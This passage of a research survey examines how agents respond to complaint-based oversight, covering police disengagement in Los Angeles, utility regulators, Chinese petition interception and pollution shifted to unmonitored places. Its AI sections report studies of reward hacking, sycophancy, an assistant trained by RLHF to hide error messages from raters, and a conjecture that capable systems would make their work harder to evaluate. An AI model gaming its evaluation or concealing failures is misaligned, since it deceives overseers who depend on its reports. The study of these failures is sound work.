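Richter and Kusner prove that the obvious method, auditing the most-reported organisation some of the time and a random one otherwise, does little better than purely random audits. With ten organisations and δ at 0.1, the auditor has to choose at random at least 89% of the time, and so misses the most-reported organisation at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% for purely random audits. The method needs this much randomness to protect a report that changes which organisation is most reported, but it uses the same amount even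 when one organisation is far ahead.

Their alternative is to keep a running count of reports about each organisation, add random noise to the counts, and audit the organisation with the highest result. The noise hides any single report, but an organisation with far more reports than the others is still likely to be audited. The noise needed grows very slowly, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of audits. However, the privacy guarantee covers each report separately, so a person who files five reports could be five times as exposed.

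This standard is much stricter than Chassang and Padró i Miquel's. In their numerical example, a report raises the chance of an investigation from about 5% to 50%, so an investigation is strong evidence of a report. The witness is safe only because retaliating would hurt the agent so much that corruption would not be worthwhile. That protection would fail against an agent who enjoys revenge or loses little by it. Richter and Kusner's guarantee holds whatever the agent wants, but they do not model whether the audits deter any wrongdoing.

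*Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) proposes a different requirement, that a principal act on a secret message only in ways that information they already had could justify. For example, an inspector who already had grounds to check a firm's accounts could act on a tip about them without revealing that the tip existed.

### When witnesses need each other

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows how a principal who waits for several people to make accusations can still fail to solve the problem when the punishment is heavy.

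Suppose a manager could abuse either of two employees. Each employee knows only what happened to them, and must decide whether to accuse the manager without knowing what the other will do. Accusers face a greater risk of retaliation if the manager escapes conviction. An employee may have private reasons to want a conviction whether or not any abuse happened. The punishment is severe, and a judge convicts if the manager is likely enough to have committed at least one offence.

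The only consistent outcome is that the judge convicts only when there are both accusations. If one were enough, two would make conviction certain, and the severe punishment would deter the manager completely. Knowing this, the judge would attribute every accusation to a grudge and never convict, so the manager would no longer be deterred.

The manager therefore abuses at most one employee. The victim can infer that the other employee probably has nothing to report, and that a lone accusation will probably fail and lead to retaliation. An employee who has not been abused thinks it more likely that the other one has been, so a false accusation looks more likely to succeed. As a result, accusations are poor evidence of guilt, and offences are common. An earlier version, Pei and Strulovici (2019), *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, shows that accusations lose all their value as evidence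 as the punishment grows without limit.

The size of the penalty matters a great deal here, unlike in Prendergast's model, where it made no difference to whether the official would refuse honestly. The direction of the effect depends on the rules. A heavier penalty makes accusations more informative and offences rarer if there is only one possible witness, or if the judge considers each charge separately.

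Judging charges separately also has a drawback, because the judge may acquit a defendant who is more likely to have committed an offence than one the judge convicts. Suppose the judge requires 90% certainty to convict, and a defendant faces two independent charges, each with an 80% chance of being true. The judge must acquit on both, even though the chance of at least one offence is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. The same judge would convict a defendant who faces a single charge with a 91% chance of being true.

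When an organisation cannot avoid pooling the charges, a moderate punishment may deter better than a severe one. One accusation can then be enough to convict, so a victim needs less support from others. Fewer managers offend, but those who do may abuse more people. Pei and Strulovici also consider giving each manager fewer subordinates and paying lone accusers. Such payments can restore the value of accusations, but they cost money and invite collusion. An organisation could also keep accusations hidden until several people have made them, as the online platform Callisto has done for sexual assault. Pei and Strulovici point out that this also protects false accusers from retaliation.

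Colleagues may also refuse to back a complaint because they fear for themselves. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models this in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, unless outsiders can verify the violation, protecting the whistleblower's job does not affect whether colleagues support the complaint. Their support depends instead on how far they are implicated themselves and how much power managers have over their careers. The result concerns only the colleagues, so job protection might still persuade the whistleblower to speak up.

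### Effort goes where complaints come from

An agent does not need to threaten anyone if the harms it causes never produce complaints. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that agents with several tasks shift effort from the ones that are hard to measure to the ones that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI.

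Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between preventing an audible harm, which people notice and complain about, and a silent one, which draws no complaints. Each harm equals (10 − effort)², where effort is the number of units spent preventing it. An even split gives the lowest possible total, 25 + 25 = 50. If the principal judges the agent only by complaints, the agent spends all ten units on the audible harm, which ends the complaints but doubles the total harm to 0 + 100 = 100.

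The result changes if the agent has some reason to care about the silent harm, such as occasional audits or a conscience.

| Weight the agent gives to silent harm | Effort on audible / silent harm | Audible harm | Silent harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 / 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 8 / 2 | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| 1 | 5 / 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Even a weight of one quarter removes almost two-thirds of the avoidable harm. It also raises the audible harm from 0 to 4, so a principal who introduces audits may get more complaints even as avoidable harm falls.

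These figures depend on how harm is calculated. Squaring makes the first units of effort on a task reduce harm the most, so abandoning a task entirely does a lot of damage. If each harm were 10 − effort, every split of effort would give the same total harm of 10.

Effort against one harm can also affect another. Suppose each unit of effort on the audible harm also counts as half a unit against the silent one, as when reading a file carefully prevents both kinds of mistake. An agent judged on complaints alone would then produce a total harm of 25, not far above the best possible 20. Effort on one task can also make another harder, and *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that multitask models cover both cases.

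Wang and Huang prove that an AI system will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out, whichever training method the developer uses. In their model, λ measures how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real goals, drives the system's behaviour. In the two-harm example, the weight on silent harm is 1 − λ. The distortion, which Wang and Huang describe as inevitable, can be very small. If λ is 0.1, total harm in the example is 50.1, barely above the minimum.

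They also apply the model to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. If raters have trouble telling an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, their ratings will give too much weight to pleasing people, and the AI will put too much effort into it, which is a form of capitulation.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to get worse as AI systems use more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so if evaluation grows only in proportion to the number of tools, it will cover a shrinking share of the interactions. Harm may not grow as fast as the number of pairs, since many of the unchecked pairs may never matter. They also conjecture that a capable enough system would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate.

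*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the results can get when an objective leaves something out. In one example, the designer of a content recommender cares equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can total at most 100. The designer tells the system to maximise only the first two, which are easier to measure.

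Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the total rises to a peak of 20, with all four at 5. A designer who checked early would therefore conclude that the objective was working. But the system's objective is still rising when the total peaks, so it keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero, for a total of 14.1.

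Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, it must become impossible or undesirable to push the world far enough in any direction, and at least one neglected quantity must be able to fall far enough. In the two-harm example, silent harm cannot exceed 100, so the damage is bounded.

They propose two remedies. The first is to make the system leave everything outside its objective unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain, but it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for the designer to keep updating the objective to include whatever currently matters most. This works if the system changes the world slowly enough and does not waste resources, but the designer must also see the full state of the world at each update. A principal who relies on complaints cannot do this when harm produces no complaints.

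These multitask results all hold even if the agent has little foresight. Wang and Huang assume only that the system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the system as a black box that keeps raising the measure it was given.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare examples of the system's behaviour and their preferences set the reward. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when raters see only part of what the system did.

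In one example, an assistant installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can attempt the installation normally, attempt it with a command that hides error messages, or skip it. If the log shows nothing, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −6, and skipping the installation 0. When the log is blank, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the outcome at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

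| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 4.4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.2 |

Training on this rater's preferences favours hiding errors. It would favour showing them if the rater thought that a blank log meant a hidden failure more than two-thirds of the time. The rater is in the same position as a principal who receives no complaints and has to decide what the silence means.

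Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. They compare the trained system with one that does what is truly best. The trained system shows deceptive inflation if, on average, raters overestimate its work by more than they overestimate the other system's, and if its work also looks better to them overall.

The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the system does worse work in order to reduce how much raters underestimate it. Suppose another installation always succeeds and is worth 10, but normally leaves a blank log. A rater who thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant skipped it will value it at 7. The assistant can print a long log to prove that it succeeded, but this annoys the user and lowers the true value to 8. Training favours the long log because the rater now values the work at 8 instead of 7. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who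 spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next week's. Making raters more suspicious of blank logs is therefore not a general solution, since it encourages the assistant to print long ones.

They prove that if training on appearances produces a system that is not truly the best, the system must show at least one of the two failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and the idea is simple. On average,

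apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The trained system has a higher apparent value than the best system but a lower true value, so either overestimation must have gone up or underestimation must have gone down.

The assistant hides errors because training rewarded behaviour that left fewer errors in the log, much as a department's rehiring rule can favour lenient graders. Hiding errors only has to have scored well in the past, so the assistant needs no plan to deceive anyone and no representation of the rater. A threat against a witness, by contrast, works only if the agent can anticipate the witness's reaction. Lang and colleagues tested their predictions in small simulations with artificial raters. Separate experiments test real language models, including a booking assistant that hides errors.

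A developer who knows what the rater could see, and what the rater believed about the rest, can correct for some of this. The correction found the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. No correction can recover information that the ratings never contained. For example, if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, the developer cannot learn from the ratings how much the rater would mind the difference.

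More recent work tries to improve the feedback or the assumptions about it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests that, in some cases, the model trained to predict ratings should be given only what the rater saw, so that it does not link the rater's judgement to events the rater knew nothing about. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an AI system's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Two raters with different beliefs about a system's abilities may therefore give different feedback on the same log.

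Raters can also misjudge an agent's behavior because its consequences have not happened yet. *RLHS* (2025) argues that uncertainty about the future can mislead training just as missing observations can, and proposes showing raters simulated consequences before they give feedback. This could reduce the reward for delaying harm, but only for harms that the simulation includes.

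## Records from police, utility regulators and petition offices

Most of these models predict that agents will behave differently once complaints become more dangerous to them. Testing this requires records of what an organisation's staff did before and after it changed how it handled complaints. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) made complaints much more dangerous to its officers in 1998 and much less so in late 2002.

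### The Los Angeles police

In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021) studied both changes. The first followed the Rampart scandal, in which members of an LAPD anti-gang squad were found to have committed serious crimes. One had robbed a bank, and another had stolen three kilos of cocaine from an evidence room. Courts overturned more than 100 convictions, and the department settled lawsuits for $125 million.

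From 1998, the department investigated every complaint against an officer. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998 and 9,244 in 2000, and the department upheld about half of them. It dismissed an average of 13 officers a year between 1992 and 1997, and 60 in 1998. Even an unfounded complaint could hurt an officer, because the department did not promote or transfer anyone with an open case, and in 1999 the average investigation took almost nine months. In a survey that year, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

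In November 2002, the independent monitor of the LAPD's reform agreement with the federal government warned that thousands of complaints had brought the complaint process almost to a standstill. Five days later, the department announced that commanding officers could set aside complaints they considered minor or frivolous, but it did not publicise the change. The effect went well beyond frivolous complaints. The department upheld 3,256 complaints in the first half of 2002 and only 916 in the first half of 2006. In the last quarters of 2006 to 2008, it upheld just 8 of 821 complaints about unauthorised force.

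Prendergast measured police activity mainly by the arrest-to-crime rate, the number of arrests divided by the number of recorded crimes. "Serious crimes" in the table are the seven that American police forces report as Part 1 crimes, from homicide to vehicle theft.

| Measure | 1998 to 2002 | After the 2002 change |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests per crime, all crimes | Down 40% | Back to the 1998 level by 2006 |
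| Arrests per crime, serious crimes | Down 29% | Still 14% below the 1998 level in 2006 |
| Narcotics arrests | Down 45% | Back to the 1998 level by 2006 |
| Use of force per serious crime | No comparable records | Up 35% |
| Street stops | No records | Up 49% by 2006 |
| Homicides | Up 49% | Down 35% by 2006 |

Prostitution arrests also fell by 40% before 2002. Prendergast writes that street stops rose by 60% to 70%, but the yearly counts show a rise of 49%, from 587,201 in 2002 to 873,701 in 2006. The records of stops and force start too late to show what happened after 1998. They exist because the reform agreement required them, so better record-keeping may explain part of the rise.

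Officers called their response "drive and wave" because they drove past problems in their patrol cars. Many told a review panel that the way to stay out of trouble and win promotion was to answer radio calls and do no more than necessary. This kind of disengagement is easiest with narcotics and prostitution, because people usually don't call the police about them and officers have to go looking.

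The Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices other parts of the county, did not change its complaint rules. Its arrest-to-crime rate varied by no more than 4% after 1998. Nine of its stations are in areas the LAPD patrols, and the rate at those stations barely changed either. The FBI and the California Highway Patrol also make some arrests on LAPD territory, and those arrests did not fall and recover as the LAPD's did. A change in the city's residents or criminals would probably have affected these other agencies too.

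The size of the effect on serious crimes is less certain. When Prendergast compared individual stations, the LAPD's arrest-to-crime rate fell relative to the Sheriff's by about a quarter if each type of crime had equal weight, but by 12% if each individual crime did. The first method gives a rare crime like homicide as much weight as theft, and homicide had the largest fall in arrests.

### Homicides and neighbourhoods

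A burglar's chance of arrest fell from 17% in 1998 to 12% in 2002, a drop that few burglars would have noticed. Arrests per homicide fell much further, from 1.08 to 0.67. Prendergast therefore expected any effect on crime to appear mainly in homicides. Homicides rose by 49% in LAPD territory between 1998 and 2002, compared with 17% in a group of neighbouring cities and no change in the Sheriff's areas. After 2002 they fell by 35% in LAPD territory while rising slightly in the Sheriff's areas.

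However, homicides had been falling faster in the LAPD's areas than in the Sheriff's before 1998, so part of the later rise could have been a return to normal after an unusually steep fall. Prendergast believes the change in oversight did affect homicides, but draws no conclusion about crime as a whole, since the LAPD's overall crime trend did not stand out from the rest of California's.

The fall in arrests was greatest in mainly Hispanic neighbourhoods. Prendergast estimates that the average Hispanic resident experienced a 10% greater reduction in the arrest-to-crime rate than the average white resident. After 2002 the rate recovered in about the same proportion for both groups, so the gap did not close. A regression on station data only weakly supports this difference. The estimate is based on who lived near each station, so it does not show whom officers stopped arresting.

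### Suspects gained a voice and victims did not

Prendergast explains the fall in arrests with a model of an officer, a suspect and a victim. The officer can do nothing, engage the suspect lawfully, or use excessive force, which makes an arrest more likely. The suspect may complain about force, and the victim may complain if the officer does nothing. An officer who intends to act lawfully still runs some risk, because the encounter may escalate or the investigator may make a mistake.

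Suppose lawful engagement is worth 3 to the officer and engagement with force is worth 5, before any penalty. An officer who intends to use force has an 80% chance of facing the penalty for it, and one who intends to act lawfully has a 20% chance. Victims have no effective way to complain, so an officer who doesn't engage faces no penalty.

| Penalty for force | Engage with force | Engage lawfully | Stay out |
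|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | −11 | −1 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the officer uses force. With a penalty of 10, the officer engages lawfully, which is what society wants. If the penalty is doubled to 20, the officer stays out. If victims' complaints added an expected penalty of 2 for staying out, the officer would engage lawfully even at the higher penalty. An organisation that gives suspects more power must therefore also give victims more.

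Prendergast argues that the 1998 change gave power only to suspects. In the first quarter of 2005, the earliest period with detailed records, the LAPD upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, but only 9 involved a failure to investigate a crime properly. Most of the others were about procedure, such as failing to count money accurately. Only about a fifth of serious crimes lead to an arrest, so a victim can rarely tell whether the officer tried to solve the case.

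The arrest figures also suggest that victims had little influence. If fear of their complaints had kept officers working, arrests for crimes with victims would have fallen much less than arrests for narcotics. But arrests for crimes other than narcotics still fell by 34%. *Going the Extra Mile*, a study of Chicago, similarly finds that the burden of complaining discourages civilians from giving feedback on the police, most of all possible crime victims who want help.

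Making it easier for victims to complain might therefore not be enough. Prendergast suggests randomly checking unsolved cases to see whether the officer followed up properly. These checks would not depend on the victim noticing anything. Body cameras might make the problem worse in some departments, because they make suspects' complaints more credible without doing the same for victims' complaints. In the example, this corresponds to raising the penalty from 10 to 20.

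### How much of the change was a fall in abuse?

In the same model, arrests can fall for a good reason. When a moderate penalty leads an officer to stop using force, the officer no longer makes some arrests that were possible only with force. The convictions that courts overturned after Rampart show that some earlier police work should not have been done. The LAPD's use of force also rose along with its arrests after 2002, so the earlier fall in arrests may well have come with less force.

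In *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*, Ba, Rim and Rivera (2024) found that Chicago officers with many misconduct allegations were 12% more likely than officers with none to make arrests that led to no charges. When the public gained access to complaint records, arrests that did not lead to a conviction fell, but officers with little misconduct responded more strongly than those with a lot.

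A fall in abuse is unlikely to explain everything that happened in Los Angeles. The arrest-to-crime rate fell for all seven serious crimes, and it is hard to believe that so many of the missing homicide arrests would have been abusive. In a 2003 survey, over 90% of officers agreed that the threat of complaints kept officers from being proactive on the street. Most of them hated the complaint system, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, but their account fits the arrest figures.

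There are no figures on how many of the missing arrests would have led to a fair conviction, so nobody can say how much of the 40% drop was neglect and how much was restraint. Prendergast declines to say whether the changes were inefficient overall, because people disagree about how much police force is acceptable in return for less crime.

The number of complaints would have been a poor guide to how officers were treating people. It fell from 7,450 in 2001 to 5,701 in 2003, while recorded uses of force rose from 1,653 in 2002 to 2,139 in 2003.

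The timing and size of the fall in arrests after 1998 make public anger a less likely explanation. Prendergast points out that the Rampart scandal broke in 1997 and 1998, but arrests did not fall sharply until 2000, when officers had had time to see how slow investigations affected careers. People were far angrier during the riots that followed the acquittal of the officers who beat Rodney King in 1991 than they were over Rampart, but the ratio of arrests to serious crimes fell by only 18% in that period, compared with 39% after 1998.

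Public anger cannot explain the recovery, because the public did not know that the rules had changed again, but a change of leadership might. William Bratton had become chief of police only weeks before the new complaint process began, and a new chief can get officers to make more stops and arrests for reasons unrelated to complaints. Comparison with the Sheriff's Department cannot separate the effect of the new chief from that of the new process, because the Sheriff's Department kept its own leadership.

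### Chicago, where officers kept working

In *The effect of police oversight on crime and misconduct allegations*, Rivera and Ba (2023) studied two events in Chicago that increased police oversight without angering the public, both connected with unexpected court rulings. According to the summary in Rivera's dissertation, *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023), reported misconduct fell after these events, while crime and officer activity did not change. After a major scandal, by contrast, crime rose without an equivalent rise in arrests, and officers made fewer stops and used less force. Rivera and Ba conclude that earlier studies of scandals had confused the effects of oversight with those of outrage.

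An earlier version, *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct* (Ba and Rivera, 2019), reports that officers learned the news from police union memos, which warned them how complaints could now affect their careers. Serious complaints then fell with no measurable loss of effort.

Officers' activity held steady, which rules out any large disengagement. But misconduct is measured here by complaints, which could have fallen because officers treated people better or because they made people less willing to report them. Other work on Chicago makes real improvement more plausible. Rozema and Schanzenbach found that officers committed less misconduct after the department upheld an allegation against them, and found no sign that these officers had moved to desk duty or stopped making an effort. Their study appears in *Academic work citing CPDP*, Invisible Institute's list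 of research that uses the city's police data.

*Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022) studies Chicago, where complaints are assigned to supervisors almost at random and some supervisors obtain the sworn statements needed for a full investigation more often than others. Officers whose complaints went to these stricter supervisors received fewer new complaints over the next three months. They also made more arrests than other officers before a scandal in the city but fewer after it, which makes the results harder to fit to a single explanation.

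The size of the threat may explain why Los Angeles and Chicago differ. The LAPD investigated everyone, froze careers for months and had more than 9,500 complaints pending at the end of 2000. In terms of the earlier example, Chicago's officers may have faced a penalty of 10 and the LAPD's a penalty of 20. This is a guess, since nobody has measured the two threats on a common scale.

Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, found that police disengagement in Seattle had no detectable effect on public safety. After a federal investigation of the police began there in 2011, officers immediately made far fewer stops in minority neighbourhoods, especially traffic stops and stops for suspicious activity. The abandoned stops had probably prevented little crime. Some oversight seems not to change officers' behaviour. Mikdash (2023) found that internal investigations,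 even those that ended in a suspension, reduced neither officers' effort nor their use of force.

### Utility commissions and the length of a term

A regulator can disengage by leaving prices alone. In the United States, state commissions set the prices that private electricity companies may charge, which must cover the company's allowed costs and a fair return on its assets. Those prices stay in place until the next formal review, which either the company or the commission can request. A company will ask for a review if its costs have risen. If its costs have fallen, it can keep the difference until the commission requests a review, where the commission has to defend its case at a hearing.

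Leaver used these reviews to test the minimal squawk model, in which regulators are lenient with firms to avoid public criticism. The data do not measure how much commissioners feared criticism, so Leaver used the length of their fixed terms instead. In the model, shorter terms increase that fear, so longer terms should lead to more reviews, particularly when costs are falling. If companies instead buy favours from commissioners, which is easier over a long term, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews.

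The working paper covers 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five of the states changed the length of their terms, and their average term fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. In those five states, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms throughout. The extra fall of 26 percentage points fits the minimal squawk model, but its standard error is about 15 points, so it is weak evidence by itself.

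Leaver then estimated the effect of term length, controlling for each company's costs, state politics and recent reviews. Going from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen the most and zero for those whose costs had risen the most. This pattern is stronger evidence than the average effect, because a general preference for reviews would not depend on whether costs had just fallen.

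Each extra year in a term was also associated with a household electricity price about 0.067 cents lower per kilowatt-hour. Leaver puts the saving at about $20 per household per year, but this assumes that an average household used some 30,800 kilowatt-hours, roughly three times the usual figure, so the saving was probably closer to $7.

The yearbooks that list the reviews do not consistently record who asked for them, so some of the extra reviews could have been requests for higher prices. If most were, however, longer terms should have gone with higher bills. Commissioners with longer terms may also hold more reviews because they know their job better. Leaver answers that reviews dropped as soon as states shortened terms, before commissioners could have lost any experience. Allowing for a rough measure of experience also strengthened the link between long terms and reviews at times of falling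 costs.

A harder objection is that states choose how long the terms are. A state that shortens them may be changing its attitude to regulation in other ways, and controls for politics and other features of the commission only partly account for this. Some tests that compared each company only with itself over time gave results in the expected direction, but these were too imprecise to count as evidence.

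Commissioners also have critics other than the companies. Hauge, Jamison and Prieger (2011), in *Oust the Louse*, found that commissioners are more likely to lose their posts when electricity prices are higher. This would presumably push them to keep bills down, especially if their terms are short. This pressure works against what Leaver found, so it cannot easily explain that pattern.

The results are clearer evidence against the theory that companies buy favours than for any particular alternative. Longer terms did not reduce the number of reviews in any of the main tests. But the data contain no record of a company criticising a regulator, or of a regulator giving in to avoid criticism.

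### China's petition offices

Chinese citizens can take a grievance to a government petition office, in a system known as *xinfang*, or "letters and visits". If the local office does not help, many try a higher level of government, and some go as far as Beijing. The national leadership uses these petitions to detect problems with local officials.

For years, Chinese authorities ranked local governments partly on how many of their residents took petitions to higher levels of government, and a high number could damage an official's career. Under a rule called the "one-vote veto", failure to keep the peace could cancel out good results in everything else. An official could improve the ranking by settling grievances, but many grievances were expensive to settle or were about the official's own decisions. It was often easier to stop the petitioners, so local governments sent people to Beijing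 to intercept them before a national office registered them and take them home. Some local governments held petitioners in unofficial detention centres known as black jails.

Interception stops people at the last step before their complaint is recorded. It leaves the original grievance unresolved and adds a new one, but the county's ranking improves. A national official cannot tell from the ranking whether a county treats its residents well or stops petitioners at the railway station.

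In 2013, the national petition bureau stopped ranking provinces in this way. The following year, the central government called for an online system to receive petitions and publish the replies, which would make petitions harder to lose. Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025), in *Mechanical Responsiveness*, studied the system in a district of about 1.1 million people in a large, unnamed city. Superiors there judge officials on how quickly they handle petitions, how many they answer, how satisfied the public is, and how many people petition again about the same problem. The last measure is still a count of complaints. The district's own petition app adds a seven-day deadline, and officials who miss it face discipline.

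Hu and colleagues analysed 861 petitions that the district had published with its replies, and interviewed 28 petition officials and 22 petitioners.

| Response | Share of petitions | Public satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Officials solved the problem | 31% | 92% |
| Officials took some action but may not have solved it | 38% | 62% |
| Officials only replied | 31% | 31% |

Many of the solved cases were easy. Officials fully dealt with 86% of requests for information, such as how to apply for a newborn's health insurance. Without those requests, the share of solved cases falls to about 23%. Officials reported completing 91% of environmental complaints, meaning that they had followed the procedure and told the petitioner the outcome, but they had solved only 32%. When residents asked for the removal of chemical plants that gave off toxic gas, officials replied about a suspended rural housing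 project.

The true picture may be worse, because officials choose which petitions to publish. Until 2024 they had to publish at least 30% of each year's cases, and they left out sensitive ones. Disputes about relocation and unfinished housing almost never appeared. Petitions that skipped the local level also increased after the district introduced its app, even though the response rate rose. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the local office was not solving the underlying problems.

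Officials sometimes send empty replies for reasons other than avoiding blame. A petition office can ask other departments to act but cannot order them to, and some requests have no legal basis or no budget. An official who must reply within seven days but has no authority to fix the problem may be able to send only a polite answer.

In one case, the office helped more than 130 construction workers recover unpaid wages, which their employer agreed to pay within ten days. One worker wanted the money in five and complained about the attitude of the junior official who told him to wait. Her superiors reprimanded her and used the case to warn the rest of the staff. Like a police officer who drives past, she had found that helping people exposes an official to complaints, and she told the researchers that she had learned to be "cold and neutral" with petitioners.

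The satisfaction ratings are more informative than the response rate. Ratings were much higher where officials had solved the problem, while a reply counted towards the response rate whether or not it solved anything. But only 409 of the 861 cases were rated, and any member of the public could rate a case, not just the petitioner.

### What the records can show about cause

The LAPD's records are unusually useful because its rules changed in both directions. An unrelated trend that explained a fall in arrests would also have had to reverse at about the time the rules did, and only on one side of the boundary with the Sheriff's Department. Only a few of the states Leaver studies changed their terms, so the rest of the evidence comes from comparing different states. Hu and colleagues describe a single district and have no comparison group. Their interviews show why officials send empty replies,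 but not how many more problems those officials would solve if their superiors judged them differently.

Who creates the record also matters. Police officers decide whether to write up an incident as a crime, so the arrest-to-crime rate could change just because officers record incidents differently. To check this, Prendergast also compared arrests with telephone calls to the police and with patrol units sent out, and found much the same fall and recovery. Homicides are another useful check because officers cannot easily leave them out of the statistics. The Chinese officials, by contrast, selected the cases and wrote the replies that make up their own record.

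Department-wide figures do not show whether individual officers changed their behavior. In the two years after the LAPD introduced automatic investigations, it dismissed 113 officers, and many others left to avoid an investigation. If the most active officers left, arrests would have fallen even if the rest worked as before. These departures probably do not explain the whole pattern, since the dismissed officers did not come back when arrests recovered. Prendergast also cannot tell whether officers decided separately or together to do less, or how far their supervisors allowed it.

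Records also don't show what effect a single complaint has, because people complain more where there is more to complain about. To separate the effect of complaints from the effect of the harm behind them, someone has to vary the complaints deliberately, as researchers did in an experiment with appeals to Chinese pollution regulators.

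## Harm moved to places, times and people that produce no complaints

Researchers have to look for harm that produces no complaints in other sources, such as satellite images, medical records or interviews with staff. Finding such harm does not show that anyone deliberately put it there to avoid complaints. A factory's smoke may drift over people who have no say in its permit, but the company may have chosen the site simply because land was cheap on that side of the state.

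### Telling shifting from silence

An agent has shifted harm if the harm would have fallen elsewhere had people been paying attention to different places. If it would have fallen in the same place anyway, it just went unreported. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but attention sometimes varies for reasons unrelated to the harm, such as the calendar or the wind. If the harm varies with attention in those cases, the agent is probably responding to the attention.

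Where attention does not vary, a comparison group can help. Suppose 30% of smoky factories stand near a state's downwind border. This is little evidence that smoke affected where they were built if 30% of clean factories stand there too, since border land may be cheap or close to a river. If only 20% of clean factories do, the ten-point difference needs an explanation that involves smoke. The most direct evidence is a memo or an admission by the decision-makers, but these are rare.

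Even when there is good evidence that an agent has shifted harm, complaints may not be the reason. The agent may be avoiding an inspector or protecting a published score. The remedy depends on the reason, because a new complaint line, for example, will not stop a factory from polluting between inspections.

### Polluters near the downwind border

Smoke that crosses a state line harms people who cannot vote out the officials who permitted it. Monogan, Konisky and Woods (2017), in *Gone with the Wind*, tested whether this affects where polluters locate in the United States. They used a spatial point pattern model, a statistical method for explaining where events occur. Major air polluters were significantly more likely than a control group of other industrial facilities to be near a state's downwind border.

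The control group addresses the most obvious alternative explanation, that industry of every kind gathers near borders. The pattern was also stronger for facilities with highly toxic emissions, as one would expect if emissions are the reason for it. Monogan and colleagues found a weaker pattern in states with strong environmental programmes and a stronger one in states that rely more on financial incentives to attract factories. This suggests that state governments have some influence over the pattern.

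Indiana University's summary of the study, *Air polluters more likely to locate near downwind state borders* (2017), adds that the pattern is stronger in states with many environmental organisations, and suggests that firms may be avoiding local opposition. Only this finding bears directly on complaints, and it has other possible explanations, since states with many such organisations probably differ from the rest in other ways. A state government that cares about its own residents' health also has a reason to prefer sites near the downwind border, even if nobody would have objected to other sites.

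In *Downwind and Out*, Morehouse and Rubin (2026) combined the historical locations of power plants with county and state borders and prevailing wind directions. They found that decision-makers disproportionately put coal plants where less of the pollution would fall on the home county or state. Natural gas plants, which pollute less, did not follow this pattern.

Coal plants need a lot of water, and rivers often form borders, but this probably doesn't explain why plants would be sited near downwind borders in particular. A river that is one state's downwind border is usually its neighbour's upwind border, so a need for water should draw plants to both banks.

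These studies are good evidence that somebody took the wind and the border into account. They don't establish who did (Morehouse and Rubin allow for firms, regulators or both) or that the motive was to avoid complaints. People across the border can complain, but their own state government did not issue the permit and cannot withdraw it. The federal government answers to people on both sides of the border. In an article for LSE (2017), Monogan and colleagues discuss a federal rule, upheld by the Supreme Court in 2014, that limits pollution blowing into other states. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the upwind state gains from the polluting activity "without bearing all the costs".

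### Pollution on days when nobody measures it

Monitoring can vary over time as well as across borders. Under the federal Clean Air Act, some air-quality monitors take a sample only once every six days, on dates known in advance. Using satellite data, which do not depend on that schedule, Zou (2021) found in *Unwatched Pollution* that air quality in these areas was significantly worse on unmonitored days.

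The six-day cycle makes other explanations unlikely, because neither the weather nor the working week follows it. Sampling every six days covers each day of the week exactly once in 42 days, so lower activity on Sundays cannot produce the gap.

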